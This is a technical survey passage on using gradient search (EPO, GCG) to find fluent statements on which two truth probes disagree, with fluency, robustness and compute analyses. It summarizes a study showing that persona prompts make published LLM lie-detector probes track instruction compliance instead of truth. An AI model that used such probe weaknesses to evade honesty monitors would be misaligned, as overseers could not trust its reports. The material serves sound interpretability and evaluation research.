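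Cardoso and colleagues give some evidence against a strong penalty from the start. They ran GCG on 50 mostly difficult sparse-autoencoder features with a constant penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.3, 1, 3 or 9, and higher weights gave lower activations across the whole set. This result counts against the argument that penalties smooth the objective and keep the search out of poor local optima. It doesn't show that a growing penalty works better, because the paper doesn't compare ADAPT with and without its schedule.

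### ContextBench

Graham and colleagues included 205 sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in ContextBench to test fluent search on model internals. They chose features that vary in how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. Each method had to produce text that strongly activated a feature. They compared the methods using each one's best text with a mean cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range based on human-written text. The lower limit excludes text that achieves low cross-entropy by repeating itself.

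Five people rated 80 texts to check whether cross-entropy reflects fluency. The texts came from another task in the benchmark, in which a method rewrites one sentence of a short story to change the word the model predicts next. The rank correlation between the average rating and negative cross-entropy was 0.94. This is strong support, but the sample combined four methods of very different quality, including direct writing by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A measure that separates good methods from bad ones can still rank similar sentences poorly. The band's upper limit, a cross-entropy of 9, is also generous. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100 and lies almost five standard deviations above the Pile average for 12-token slices, though the models and text lengths differ.

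Two variants of EPO add larger edits from a language model:

- **EPO-Assist** gives GPT-4o the current texts every 50 rounds. GPT-4o paraphrases the strongest ones and writes new candidates based on patterns it finds in them, and the gradient search then continues from the results.
- **EPO-Inpainting** works every 15 rounds. It freezes the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the activation, and freezes each of the others with a probability of 25%. LLaDA, a model that can fill gaps using the words on both sides, then rewrites the rest.

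On the 102 Gemma features for which Graham and colleagues give detailed results, EPO-Inpainting beat standard EPO on 60% and lost on 37%. EPO-Assist won on 57% and lost on 38%. The average activation, as a multiple of the highest activation in a text corpus, was 3.11 for EPO, 3.56 for EPO-Assist and 3.79 for EPO-Inpainting. The confidence intervals overlap, so the gains are plausible but modest. The improvement from rewriting was clearer on the stories, where EPO-Assist beat EPO on 68.8%.

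Prompted directly, GPT-4o beat EPO on 87.5% of the stories, where it was given the word the model should predict. EPO beat GPT-4o on 97.3% of the features, where GPT-4o was given a written description and example texts. Some of the descriptions were too broad or misleading. If a researcher already suspects that two probes differ on common misconceptions, asking a language model for misconceptions may be better than gradient search. Gradient search is more useful when nobody can yet describe the difference.

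The variants would need some adaptation for truth probes. EPO-Inpainting needs a measure of how much each token contributes to the target. A linear probe that averages over token positions provides this directly, because its score is the average of the scores at each position. For a probe that uses only the last token, the program would have to estimate each token's contribution by replacing the token and measuring the change in the score. With two probes, the program should freeze tokens that matter to either score, because replacing the words that keep $b$ low would remove the disagreement even if $a$ stayed high.

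A fluency penalty also doesn't stop the search from taking shortcuts. In one story, the goal was to make the model predict "rash" as a description of a healthcare plan. EPO put "shingles" and "fever" into the sentence it could edit, which made "rash" likely as a skin condition instead. In a sample of 20 stories, both EPO and GCG inserted the target word itself in 8, compared with 2 for EPO-Assist. A search on truth probes might similarly insert "myth" or "officially" to change one probe's score without making the text less fluent. The program can reject text that contains banned words, as Thompson and colleagues did with "dog".

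In the audit experiment described earlier, EPO recovered text close to the hidden condition only when it targeted a linear probe. To train that probe, Graham and colleagues needed prompts labelled by whether they met the condition. Training truth probes requires labelled true and false statements, or contrast pairs, but no examples of text on which the probes disagree.

### Why EPO wins one comparison and loses the other

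Two published comparisons of EPO with GCG seem to contradict each other, though the experiments differed in several ways. In ContextBench, EPO reached a higher activation than GCG on 92.4% of features. In Cardoso and colleagues' evaluation of ADAPT, GCG did better on 63.2%.

| | ContextBench | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 102 | 486 |
| Texts that count | cross-entropy 3 to 9 | all |
| Texts GCG optimizes per run | 1 | 6, independently |
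| Slots in EPO's population | 8 | 6 |
| Rounds | 150 | 50 |
| Tokens per text | 36 | 10 for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO |

The fluency band in ContextBench excludes much of GCG's output. Only 124 of GCG's 306 texts fell inside it, compared with 754 of EPO's 838, and GCG had no eligible text for 22 of the 102 features. ADAPT compares methods by raw activation, so GCG's gibberish counts in full. GCG also gets six independent attempts there, and only the best one counts. EPO has six slots too, but they share a population, and much of the search goes toward fluent versions of the same text.

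The band explains only part of EPO's advantage over GCG. When Graham and colleagues included every text regardless of fluency, EPO's average activation was still higher, at 3.33 times the corpus maximum compared with 2.18 for GCG. This is probably partly because GCG had fewer texts per run in ContextBench. But when they maximized the average activation over all tokens instead of the highest one, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of features even within the band. This may be because repeating an effective token raises the average and also keeps the cross-entropy low.

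A fair comparison of methods for making two truth probes disagree would give each method the same number of candidate texts and count only those that meet a fluency limit chosen in advance.

### Evidence against penalties

Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a penalty makes the results easier to interpret. Three raters, one of them a co-author, compared texts from plain GCG, GCG with a penalty ($\lambda=1$), and ADAPT on 60 features. They saw an explanation of each feature and corpus examples that activated it, then rated how recognizable the feature's pattern was in each text, from 1 (no pattern) to 5 (an obvious match). Agreement between raters was moderate (Krippendorff's $\alpha$ of 0.65, where 1 is perfect). Adding the penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings. For plain GCG, texts with higher activations got higher ratings (correlation 0.645), and those that exceeded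 the corpus maximum were overwhelmingly recognizable. ADAPT got significantly better ratings than either version of GCG, but it differs from GCG in so many other ways that the improvement can't be attributed to its penalty.

This is good evidence that a penalty of that size isn't needed for a person to recognize a known pattern. A rater who knows that a feature responds to magnets can see the pattern in a jumble of words about magnetism. The string "berrybanan botanisch !false peel" similarly suggests what the probes might be responding to, but it makes no claim that a person could mark as true or false, so a search for disagreement needs readable text.

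Keeping a prompt readable can make it less effective. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) studied prompts that look like nonsense but affect a model like an ordinary instruction. It started from instructions such as "Describe the star formation process", collected 100 responses from the chat model Vicuna-7B, and used GCG to find a different prompt that made those responses as likely as possible. It compared each new prompt with the original by KL divergence, which is zero when two prompts lead to the same distribution of responses. A garbled prompt that included "of stars efect" had a divergence of 4.4, so it matched the original's effect more closely than GPT-4's readable suggestion, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3.

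Adding a fluency penalty produced prompts with fewer strange tokens, but they were less faithful to the original. The version without the penalty was closer to the original on 70 of 100 instructions. Part of this difference may be noise, because both versions started from a randomly chosen GPT-4 suggestion, and some suggestions were much better than others. The penalized prompts were also often still garbled. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", the penalized search produced a few nonsense syllables followed by "when atomic weapons född used".

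Melamed and colleagues also tried restricting the vocabulary to tokens that occur in an English corpus, which excluded about 15,000 of 32,000 tokens. This removed most of the odd characters and had no significant effect on fidelity. The restriction is easy to add to a disagreement search in English, though the remaining tokens can still combine into nonsense.

Another of their tests suggests that running an unpenalized search and then deleting the nonsense by hand often won't work. When they replaced a single token with a marker for an unknown word, the effect of the optimized prompts generally changed more than that of the natural ones. Few of the strange tokens were irrelevant to the prompt's effect. An edited text is therefore useful only if the probes still disagree when they are run on it again.

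### What low cross-entropy rewards

Cross-entropy measures predictability, and repetition is predictable. Once a phrase has appeared, a language model gives a high probability to its next words when it starts again. Suppose the four tokens of a phrase have an average surprise of 5 and each token of a repetition has a surprise of 0.2. A 12-token text that contains the phrase three times has a mean cross-entropy of

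$$\frac{4\times5+8\times0.2}{12}=1.8$$

The phrase alone scores 5, so writing it three times looks like a large gain in fluency. Raising $\lambda$ makes this problem worse. A lower limit on the score, such as ContextBench's 3, catches many cases of repetition, and the program can also reject texts that repeat a sequence of several tokens.

An average can also hide a single bad token. If eleven tokens have a surprise of 3 and the twelfth has 14, the mean is 3.9, close to the Pile average. The twelfth token might be a stray symbol that changes both probe scores. A limit on each token's surprise would flag it, but the limit can't be too strict because rare names and technical terms are surprising too.

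Generic text also gets a low cross-entropy, because its common phrases are easier to predict than the words in specific claims. Graham and colleagues list generic sentences and repetition among the limitations of cross-entropy, as well as its dependence on the model used to measure it.

The penalty's preference for predictable text probably isn't neutral between probe A, which tracks truth, and probe B, which tracks common belief. "Bananas are fruits" is more predictable than "Bananas are berries", but both probes score it as true. The penalty therefore works against little-known truths, which the search needs when A should score a sentence as true and B as false. It may help when the scores should be reversed. "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" is false but so widely repeated that it scores as very fluent under a language model. If a search finds many popular falsehoods and few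 surprising truths, the penalty may be responsible for part of the difference. Using a threshold instead of a constant penalty reduces this bias, because both kinds of sentence can fall below the threshold and incur no penalty.

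## From fluent text to a statement a person can judge

A fluency threshold removes gibberish, but fluent text may still contain nothing a person can mark as true or false. The text must also assert something that is definitely true or false, and a labeler must be able to find out which.

### Four properties

Each text in this table except the last lacks the next property in the sequence.

| Text | Fluent | Makes an assertion | Definite truth value | Checkable |
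|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which fruits are berries? | yes | no | no | no |
| Bananas taste better than apples. | yes | yes | no | no |
| The people of Lisbon ate an even number of bananas on 3 May 1921. | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Botanists classify the banana as a berry. | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A linear probe scores all four, so optimizing its score does not favor the last. One text that Thompson and colleagues found with EPO was "Community Center and Northwinds ISD, speaks during the". Its perplexity of 47 is ordinary for its length, but it contains no assertion.

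A text that asserts something but has no single truth value can be harder to notice than one that asserts nothing. "Bananas are berries" is true in the botanical sense of "berry" and false in the everyday sense. A labeler thinking of the everyday sense would mark it false, which would count in favour of probe B, the one for common belief, even if probe A had correctly tracked the botanical fact. "Botanists classify the banana as a berry" avoids the problem, but it is a different text, so the probes need to score it again.

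Whether a labeler can check a statement depends on their time and sources. Memory is a poor source here because the search is meant to find statements that people commonly get wrong, and labelers hold common beliefs too.

### Constraints inside the search

A template fixes most of the sentence and leaves one or more slots for the search to fill. For example, "In botany, the ___ is a berry" ensures that the text makes an assertion and specifies the sense of "berry". The scores below are invented.

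| Filler | In fact | $a$ | $b$ | $\min(a,-b)$ | $\min(-a,b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blueberry | true | 1.9 | 2.2 | −2.2 | −1.9 |
| apple | false | −1.8 | −1.6 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| tomato | true | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| banana | true | 1.4 | −1.7 | 1.4 | −1.7 |
| strawberry | false | −1.3 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 1.3 |
| Tuesday | meaningless | 1.6 | −1.8 | 1.6 | −1.8 |

With a minimum margin of 1, the probes confidently disagree on "banana", which A labels "true" and B labels "false". The verdicts are reversed for "strawberry". A strawberry is not botanically a berry, because its flesh grows from the base of the flower instead of the ovary. The disagreement on "tomato" is too weak to count. "Tuesday" has the highest value in the table, so the slot must be restricted to a list of fruits to keep the optimization from choosing it and producing a sentence that nobody can label.

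Finding disagreements in both directions also rules out the simple explanation that the fixed words "In botany" raise $a$ and lower $b$ by the same amount for every filler. That shift could explain the banana result, but not the strawberry result as well.

Templates also avoid the plateau problem, because the program can replace whole words, or several slots, at once. With 200 fruits and five botanical classes there are only 1,000 sentences, so the program can score them all without gradients. But the search can only find disagreements on subjects and in sentence forms that the researcher thought of.

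Small edits to a statement of known truth allow more variety. The original's scores provide a baseline, and a reader can see which word changed them. But the original's label no longer applies if the edit changes the meaning. Allowing only edits that preserve meaning would keep the label valid but leave very few options, as *HotFlip*'s word-replacement rules did. A strict limit on the number of edits can also make the target unreachable, since changing one word can't turn "Whales are mammals" into "Bananas are berries".

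Restricting the vocabulary to common words removes code and word fragments, but also the technical terms needed to state many little-known truths. Banning particular words preserves more variety, but an optimizer can often substitute a related word. When Thompson and colleagues banned "dog", several of the resulting texts contained "canine". A ban on "myth" might similarly lead to "legend".

Short texts leave less room for shortcuts and are quicker to check, but the extra words in "Botanists classify the banana as a berry" make its truth value definite. A fixed number of tokens can also cut a text off mid-word, as in one of Thompson and colleagues' 12-token texts, which ends "has not escaped entirely un". They note that EPO does not require a constant length.

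Finally, a language model can reject candidates that aren't statements by answering a question such as "Does this text make a claim that a reference book could confirm or refute?" With the EPO settings described earlier, a run tests 76,800 candidates, so filtering only the best few texts at intervals saves compute. The filter should judge the text's form and not its plausibility, since a model might reject "Bananas are berries" as absurd when the search is meant to find such sentences. Among so many candidates, some non-statements will pass by chance, and the search will keep them if their scores are good.

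A person therefore still has to read the results. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of yes-no questions with clear answers. They used one language model to propose questions and another to filter the responses, and the first author then checked every remaining question, response and label by hand.

### Right score, wrong meaning

Even with these constraints, a search can meet its objective in a way unrelated to the intended meaning. In the ContextBench story about a healthcare plan, Graham and colleagues let EPO rewrite only one sentence, "He had worked with policy researchers and studied similar systems internationally", to make the word "rash" more likely. A sentence about a hasty politician would have given "rash" its intended meaning. EPO instead produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus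 fever headache", which made "rash" more likely by bringing in the skin condition.

Graham and colleagues call this solution nonsensical, but a fluent version would still have the wrong meaning. "He had shingles, a fever and a headache" reads well and would presumably make "rash" more likely for the same reason. In another of their stories, EPO found an almost fluent shortcut by adding "however" to the end of "He installed new locks and an advanced alarm system". The model's probable description changed from "secure" to "vulnerable", although the sentence mentions no weakness. Such cases were rare. In the sample of 20 stories, EPO exploited a double meaning once and a conjunction once, while GCG exploited a double meaning twice.

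The word "berry" could cause the same kind of error in a search on truth probes. A researcher can test for this by scoring two explicit versions, "In botany, the banana is a berry" and "In cooking, the banana is a berry". If A tracks truth and B tracks common belief, A should score the botanical version as true and the cooking version as false, while B should probably score both as false. If the probes agree on both versions, the ambiguity of the original sentence probably caused the disagreement.

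Graham and colleagues point out that a shortcut can be informative when it shows that a feature responds to particular words rather than to a concept. A shortcut can show the same thing about a truth probe, but a researcher has to recognize it as a shortcut first.

### Searching the statement or the text before it

The input to the model can be a preamble followed by a statement. If the search changes only the preamble, the statement stays readable and its label is known in advance. But truth directions are sensitive to context, so a preamble may reverse a probe's classification of the statement for reasons unrelated to truth or common belief.

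Schouten and colleagues measured this sensitivity by placing premises before a hypothesis. In one example, the premises were that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in the northern winter, and the hypothesis was about when New York has its shortest days. They trained a logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7B without any premises. The probe gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 when they appeared alone, 0.78 when they followed from their premises, and 0.24 when they contradicted them.

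Irrelevant text changed the probe's probabilities about as much as relevant text did. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated statements, then divided the resulting change in probability by the change the real premises had caused. The ideal ratio is 0, but this probe scored 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated statements. Training with premises lowered the ratios to 0.52 and 0.58.

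A search over preambles can exploit this sensitivity, so its results need controls. The program can place the preamble it found before a reference set of ordinary statements. If $b$ falls by 3 on all of them, the preamble has only shifted probe B's scores, and standardizing them again with the preamble in place will remove the disagreement. A fall limited to statements about fruit would be more interesting. The program can also replace the preamble with random characters of the same length. If the disagreement remains, the preamble's meaning didn't cause it.

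Some preambles change what the statement means. After "In this story, bananas are vegetables", a labeler can't tell whether "Bananas are fruits" is a claim about the story or about the world. The researcher should decide which claim the labeler should judge and exclude preambles that leave it unclear.

Short, readable preambles can have very different effects on different probes. Von Klinski and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B with personas such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and asked it questions on which the persona contradicts established fact. They also collected the correct answers it gave to those questions when acting as an ordinary assistant. They then placed both answers to each question after the same persona prompt and measured how well eight published probes and one of their own ranked correct answers above incorrect ones.

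The table gives the AUROC for four of these probes. In the "original prompts" column, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed just by telling the prompts apart. The compliance test separates whether an answer is true from whether it follows instructions. Its prompts asked for answers in square brackets, but the correct answer to "What is 7+6?" appeared as "(13)" and a wrong one as "[11]".

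| Training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

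An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe usually ranks incorrect answers above correct ones. After the same persona prompt, the chat-statement probe usually ranked the correct answer higher and the "Did you lie?" probe usually ranked it lower, so the two must have disagreed about many answers. On the compliance test, the three probes from earlier work all seem to have tracked obedience more than correctness.

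This is unusually direct evidence that readable context can make probes disagree. However, people wrote the persona prompts or revised them with a language model, rather than finding them through a search. The chat-statement probe reads the end of the answer, while the "Did you lie?" probe reads the reply to a follow-up question, so some of the difference in their scores may also come from token position rather than from the concepts they track.

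### Shortening, negating and substituting

Once a search has found a text that a person can judge, a few quick tests can show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the search returns "In botany, as every gardener knows, the ripe banana is a berry". The program can try deleting each word in turn, keep the deletion that leaves $\min(a,-b)$ highest, and repeat until every further deletion would take this value below the margin. This takes at most 78 forward passes for this 12-word sentence.

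If the text shrinks to "In botany, the banana is a berry", the gardener and the ripeness were irrelevant to the disagreement. If "banana berry" still produces the full disagreement, the probes may be responding to the pair of words instead of the claim. A shorter text may still exist, because removing two words together might preserve the disagreement even when removing either alone does not. The final text may also have lost "In botany", so someone should check again that it is definitely true or false.

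Adding "not" tests whether the probes respond to the claim. "In botany, the banana is not a berry" should change A's verdict to "false" and B's to "true". *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) replaces "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", a control that would also work here. If "ttt" reverses the verdicts too, the reversal came from inserting an extra token rather than from negation.

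Thompson and colleagues test substitutions using the same gradient shortlist as the search. At each position in a finished text, they try 32 replacement tokens and record the best and worst results. If even the best replacement greatly reduces the activation, the exact token matters. If only the worst replacement does, other tokens would work there too. The shortlist favours tokens that the gradient predicts will help, so this test could miss damage from ordinary alternatives. Adding some replacements proposed by a language model would make the test more demanding.

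With two truth probes, the program should record $a$ and $b$ separately, because many replacements change whether the statement is true. For example, replacing "banana" with "apple" should make $a$ negative. Replacing "the" with "a" should change little, so if it removes the disagreement, the result probably depends on incidental wording.

Repeating the search from new starting texts shows whether the pattern recurs. In Thompson and colleagues' 60 runs on one neuron, each run's highest activation among texts with a cross-entropy below 5 ranged from 0 to 8.6. If several independent runs start from statements about different subjects and all arrive at popular misconceptions, they are better evidence about the probes than one very high score.

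### How probes respond to rewording

If two probes disagree about a claim, they should still disagree when it is paraphrased, for example as "To a botanist, bananas are berries". But recent work suggests many truth probes are sensitive to wording, so the result is hard to interpret if they stop disagreeing.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, rearranging clauses into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so poor results could not be due simply to an old probe failing to transfer. On a set of simple statements, a linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 before the changes, but the AUROC fell as the perplexity of the altered statements rose. Translation lowered the AUROC sharply even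 though it hardly changed perplexity, while negation barely lowered the AUROC of the non-linear probes used for this comparison.

Another reason to keep the search results fluent is that activations may separate true from false less clearly on unusual text, which could make both probes less reliable. A larger model won't necessarily help, because Llama 3.1 70B was the least robust of the models tested with the non-linear probe and Gemma-3 4B was the most robust. Robustness was high for statements about sociology and marketing but low for those about world history, so a disagreement found on a history statement might be more likely to fail a rewording test.

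Haller and colleagues didn't test ordinary paraphrases, which they consider hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) did, and reports a much larger drop. The study trained an "honesty direction" on questions in their original wording, then tested it after word substitutions, restructuring, and translation into another language and back. Its AUROC fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models. But these models were fine-tuned on incorrect answers, and the direction may have depended on the training questions' wording in a way that an ordinary truth probe would not.

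Sadiekh and colleagues report more encouraging results. They trained CCS probes on pairs of harmful and safe statements and computed two measures of how consistently the probes treated opposing statements. In the larger models, these measures differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 between a dataset of negated pairs and one that also contained rephrased pairs. Replacing "not" with "ttt" changed them by 0.274 and 0.322. However, many of the statements were opinions or stereotypes rather than facts, and an average over many pairs can stay stable while individual statements' scores change.

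The model itself can also cause a failed test. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two 7-billion-parameter models answered science questions 6 to 10 percentage points less accurately after the questions were paraphrased. Some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. If the model no longer answers a question correctly once it is reworded, a change in probe A's score may not be a fault in the probe.

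The paraphrase test therefore needs a baseline. The researcher can write five paraphrases each of the found statement and a set of ordinary statements, and have a person confirm that every paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Even a real disagreement will usually shrink when the statement is paraphrased, because the search selected the original wording for its extreme scores. But if the probes keep their verdicts on nine out of ten paraphrases of ordinary statements, and the found disagreement disappears in four out of five, that disagreement probably depended on the original wording.

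### Retraining the probes

The optimizer may also have exploited quirks of the two probes used in the search. To check this, the researcher can train ten copies of each probe on different random samples of its original training data, use five copies of each in the search, and test the resulting text on the other five. If the held-out copies don't disagree on the text, the researcher can learn little from it about truth or common belief.

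Changing the kind of training data is a different test, because the new probe may track something else. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe resembles the chat-statement probe, but its training data also includes a third topic and questions where the prompt demands a wrong answer. Its AUROC on the compliance test was 1.000, compared with 0.105 for the chat-statement probe. If probes A and B disagree only on texts that contain instructions, adding questions that demand a wrong answer and retraining both probes would test whether one of them was tracking compliance.

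Passing such tests doesn't rule out other confounders. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for three: compliance, the likelihood of the answer, and a persona's private beliefs. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe had a nearly perfect AUROC on all three tests, but only 0.171 when correct and incorrect answers followed the same persona prompt.

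## What a search costs compared with filtering a corpus

Many of these checks repeat the search with new starting texts, retrained probes or a control pair, so they are practical only if a single run takes little compute. The alternative is to filter a corpus by running the model on existing statements and keeping the ones on which the probes disagree.

### Counting the operations in a run

A convenient unit of compute is the operation, a single addition or multiplication. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which compares methods for making chat models comply with requests they should refuse, uses two common rules of thumb. A forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter per token, and a backward pass takes twice as many.

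Suppose the model has $N$ parameters, and EPO keeps $M$ texts of $n$ tokens, makes $r$ children of each and runs for $T$ rounds. Each child needs one forward pass. Each parent needs a forward and a backward pass for the gradient, which together cost as much as three forward passes. The total is

$$C=2NnTM(r+3)$$

Thompson and colleagues used $T=300$, $M=8$, $r=32$ and $n=12$ on a model with 12 billion parameters. A run with these settings tests 76,800 candidates, or about 0.92 million tokens. Scoring them takes about $2.2\times10^{16}$ operations, and the gradients bring the total to $2.4\times10^{16}$. That total would be enough to score 84,000 existing statements of 12 tokens each.

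By this count, the gradients account for only 9% of the compute. That fits Thompson and colleagues' explanation that EPO is slow because every candidate needs its own forward pass. But Graham and colleagues report that the backward pass dominates both run time and memory. It uses more memory because it needs intermediate results from every layer, while a forward pass can discard them as it goes. The claim about run time is harder to reconcile with the formula, in which the backward passes take more compute than all the forward passes only if each text has fewer than one child. Graham and colleagues timed the forward and backward steps together and were comparing EPO with the language models that occasionally rewrite its texts, so they may have meant that the gradient search as a whole takes longer than the rewriting.

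Their timings support that reading. At 1.05 seconds per round, 150 rounds take about 158 seconds. In EPO-Inpainting, ten calls to LLaDA, the model that fills gaps, add about 5 seconds. In EPO-Assist, three calls to GPT-4o add about 20 seconds, which is 13% of the time the rounds take and not quite negligible.

### Operations and seconds

The published run times come from different models, graphics cards and settings.

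| Work | Model | Card | Rounds | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, EPO | Pythia-12B | RTX A6000 | 300 | 200 seconds |
| Graham and colleagues, EPO | Gemma-2-2B | RTX A6000 | 150 | 158 seconds |
| Cardoso and colleagues, four methods | Gemma 2 2B | A40 | 10 to 50 | 80 seconds |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif, GCG | Gemma-3-12B | RTX A6000 | 500 | 60 or 149 minutes |

The 80 seconds that Cardoso and colleagues report doesn't mean their methods are more efficient than EPO. Their version of GCG ran for 50 rounds on six 10-token texts, with 32 candidates per text in each round. It therefore tested 9,600 candidates on a much smaller model, which took about one-fiftieth as many operations as Thompson and colleagues' EPO run but almost half as long. With a small model and short texts, much of the time probably goes to fixed overheads, such as starting each computation and moving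 data.

Run time also depends on the implementation. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran two implementations of GCG with the same settings on the same GPU and reached nearly the same average loss. Theirs took about 60 minutes, while a popular standalone version took 149. They attribute the difference to accumulated engineering improvements and note that the slower program repeatedly clears the GPU's memory cache. Operation counts are therefore useful for comparing algorithms, but timing a few rounds gives a better estimate of how long a search will take.

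At 200 seconds per run, the 45 runs in the earlier example, each with a 5% chance of success, would take two and a half hours on one card.

### What changes the bill

A probe on an early or middle layer requires running the network only up to that layer. Layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, counting from zero, is the thirteenth of 32, so computing the probe scores takes about 41% of the computation in all the layers. The backward pass for those scores can also start at that layer instead of at the output.

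A fluency penalty removes most of this saving if the same model supplies the cross-entropy, because token probabilities come from the end of the network. One option is to run every candidate as far as layer 12 and finish the pass only for the quarter with the strongest disagreement. This takes about 55% of the compute of a full pass per candidate, but it discards fluent texts on which the probes barely disagree, including some that EPO's high-fluency slots would have kept. Another option is to measure fluency with a separate, smaller model. With a one-billion-parameter model, the total compute would be a little over half that of running all of Llama-3.1-8B. However, Thompson and colleagues got more understandable text from larger fluency models, so using a smaller one may reduce quality.

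A complete count of a search's compute includes every auxiliary model, as in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model*. In a search on truth probes, these would include the fluency model and any language model that checks whether a candidate is a statement. If the checking model is as large as the model under study and reads every candidate instead of only the best few, it roughly doubles the compute, and its instructions add more tokens to process.

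CCS probes double the number of passes, because each statement appears in two versions. If the model processes text from left to right and the versions differ only at the end, the program can avoid some of this computation. Suppose a 12-token statement is followed by a 3-token ending, either "is correct." or "is incorrect." Processing the two versions separately takes 30 tokens. If the program saves the intermediate results for the shared statement, it processes only 18. The same technique works for a fixed opening such as "In botany, the", which the program processes only once for all candidates.

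Filtering has an advantage because statements written by people don't usually need a fluency score, so a scan can stop at the probes' layer. If that layer is 41% of the way through the model, the compute used by one search with a full fluency score is enough to score about 207,000 statements instead of 84,000.

### One scan for every pair of probes

After the forward pass, a linear probe requires only one dot product per statement. For Pythia-12B, whose activations have 5,120 coordinates, scoring a statement with two probes takes about 20,000 operations, compared with 290 billion for the forward pass. At two bytes per number, the activations of 76,800 statements at one layer take up less than a gigabyte, so a researcher can save them and test new pairs of probes with very little extra computation.

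A search has to start again for each pair. Twenty probes form 190 pairs, and one EPO run on each would take as much compute as scoring 16 million statements. Searching in both directions of disagreement (A "true" with B "false", and the reverse) would double that. The corpus scan covers both directions at once, as well as control pairs and retrained copies, provided they read the same layer of the same model. If the model changes, the researcher must repeat the scan.

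Thompson and colleagues and Cardoso and colleagues both make this argument for individual features, saying that a scan is worth the compute when it serves thousands of features but takes more compute than a search for a single unusual target. A comparison can miss this difference if someone has already run the scan and its compute isn't counted. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model* acknowledges a similar problem with attacks, where a look-up table of ready-made prompts would be counted as using no compute. A fair comparison should include all, or at least a share, of the operations that produced the saved activations.

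### How many statements would a scan need?

In the Gaussian model of two probe scores with a correlation of $\rho=0.95$, the difference $a-b$ has a standard deviation of 0.32. The largest of 76,800 independent draws is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the best statement in the scan would reach $a-b\approx1.4$. A disagreement of one standard deviation on each side requires $a-b\ge2$. Scanning a hundred times as many statements would raise the best difference only to about 1.7, because the maximum of Gaussian draws grows very slowly with the number of draws.

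Filtering is much more practical at lower correlations. This table gives the probability that a random statement has $a\ge1$ and $b\le-1$, with compute measured in units of one EPO run.

| Correlation | Probability | Statements per expected find | Cost in EPO runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3.8\times10^{-3}$ | 260 | 0.003 |
| 0.8 | $5.6\times10^{-5}$ | 18,000 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | $1.5\times10^{-7}$ | 7 million | 80 |
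| 0.95 | $2.5\times10^{-12}$ | 400 billion | 5 million |

At a correlation of 0.8, filtering takes less compute than even a search that always succeeds. At 0.9, a search on one pair is the better choice if it succeeds more than about once in 80 runs. At 0.95, no realistic corpus is large enough, so only a search has a reasonable chance of success. A search can do better than filtering with the same number of candidates because each round starts from the best texts so far, so small gains can accumulate.

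The table assumes a single Gaussian cloud, while real scores form two clusters and can have heavy tails. Scoring a pilot sample of 10,000 statements would show how much this matters, and it takes about an eighth as much compute as an EPO run. The pilot gives the correlation within each class and shows how close the best statements come to the required margin.

A corpus can also be chosen deliberately. A list of a few thousand popular misconceptions and little-known facts would be a better place to look than millions of arbitrary sentences. Web text contains many sentences that nobody could mark true or false. If only one sentence in ten makes a checkable claim, the compute per useful statement is ten times as high, unless a fast filter removes the others first.

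### Does search find more than a large scan?

Three experiments compare optimized text with the best corpus examples, but none involved truth probes. In ContextBench, EPO's best text activated the target feature more strongly than the best corpus example for about 95% of the Gemma sparse-autoencoder features, with both texts limited to the benchmark's fluency band. The band is wide enough that some of the winning texts may be hard to read.

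Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a scan of 500 million tokens of the Pile, using the Pythia-12B neuron that responds to "for example". At a cross-entropy of 4, which is ordinary for text of that length, the optimized texts had activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the corpus texts. By the formula above, the scan took about eight times as much compute as the 60 EPO runs. EPO also found triggers that would be hard to find in a corpus, such as the misspelling "exmaple" and combinations like "ie for example". These triggers help explain a neuron, but in a search on truth probes, a misspelling is useful only if the result is still a statement that someone can judge.

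Their experiment on random directions gives less reason to search. They compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens on 50 directions in each of seven layers. Without a fluency limit, EPO found text that aligned more strongly with the directions than the scan did. When EPO's texts were limited to a cross-entropy below 6, the scan did slightly better, though the results were broadly similar. The comparison favoured the scan a little, because the limit didn't apply to the corpus texts.

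For linear probes on the same layer, $a-b$ is also a direction in activation space, so this is the closest of the three experiments to a search on truth probes. If the result carries over, a fluent search won't find much larger values of $a-b$ than a very large scan, but it will use less compute for a single pair of probes. The scan of 100 million tokens took about as much compute as 100 EPO runs. One EPO run for each of the 350 directions would have taken 3.5 times as much compute as the scan.

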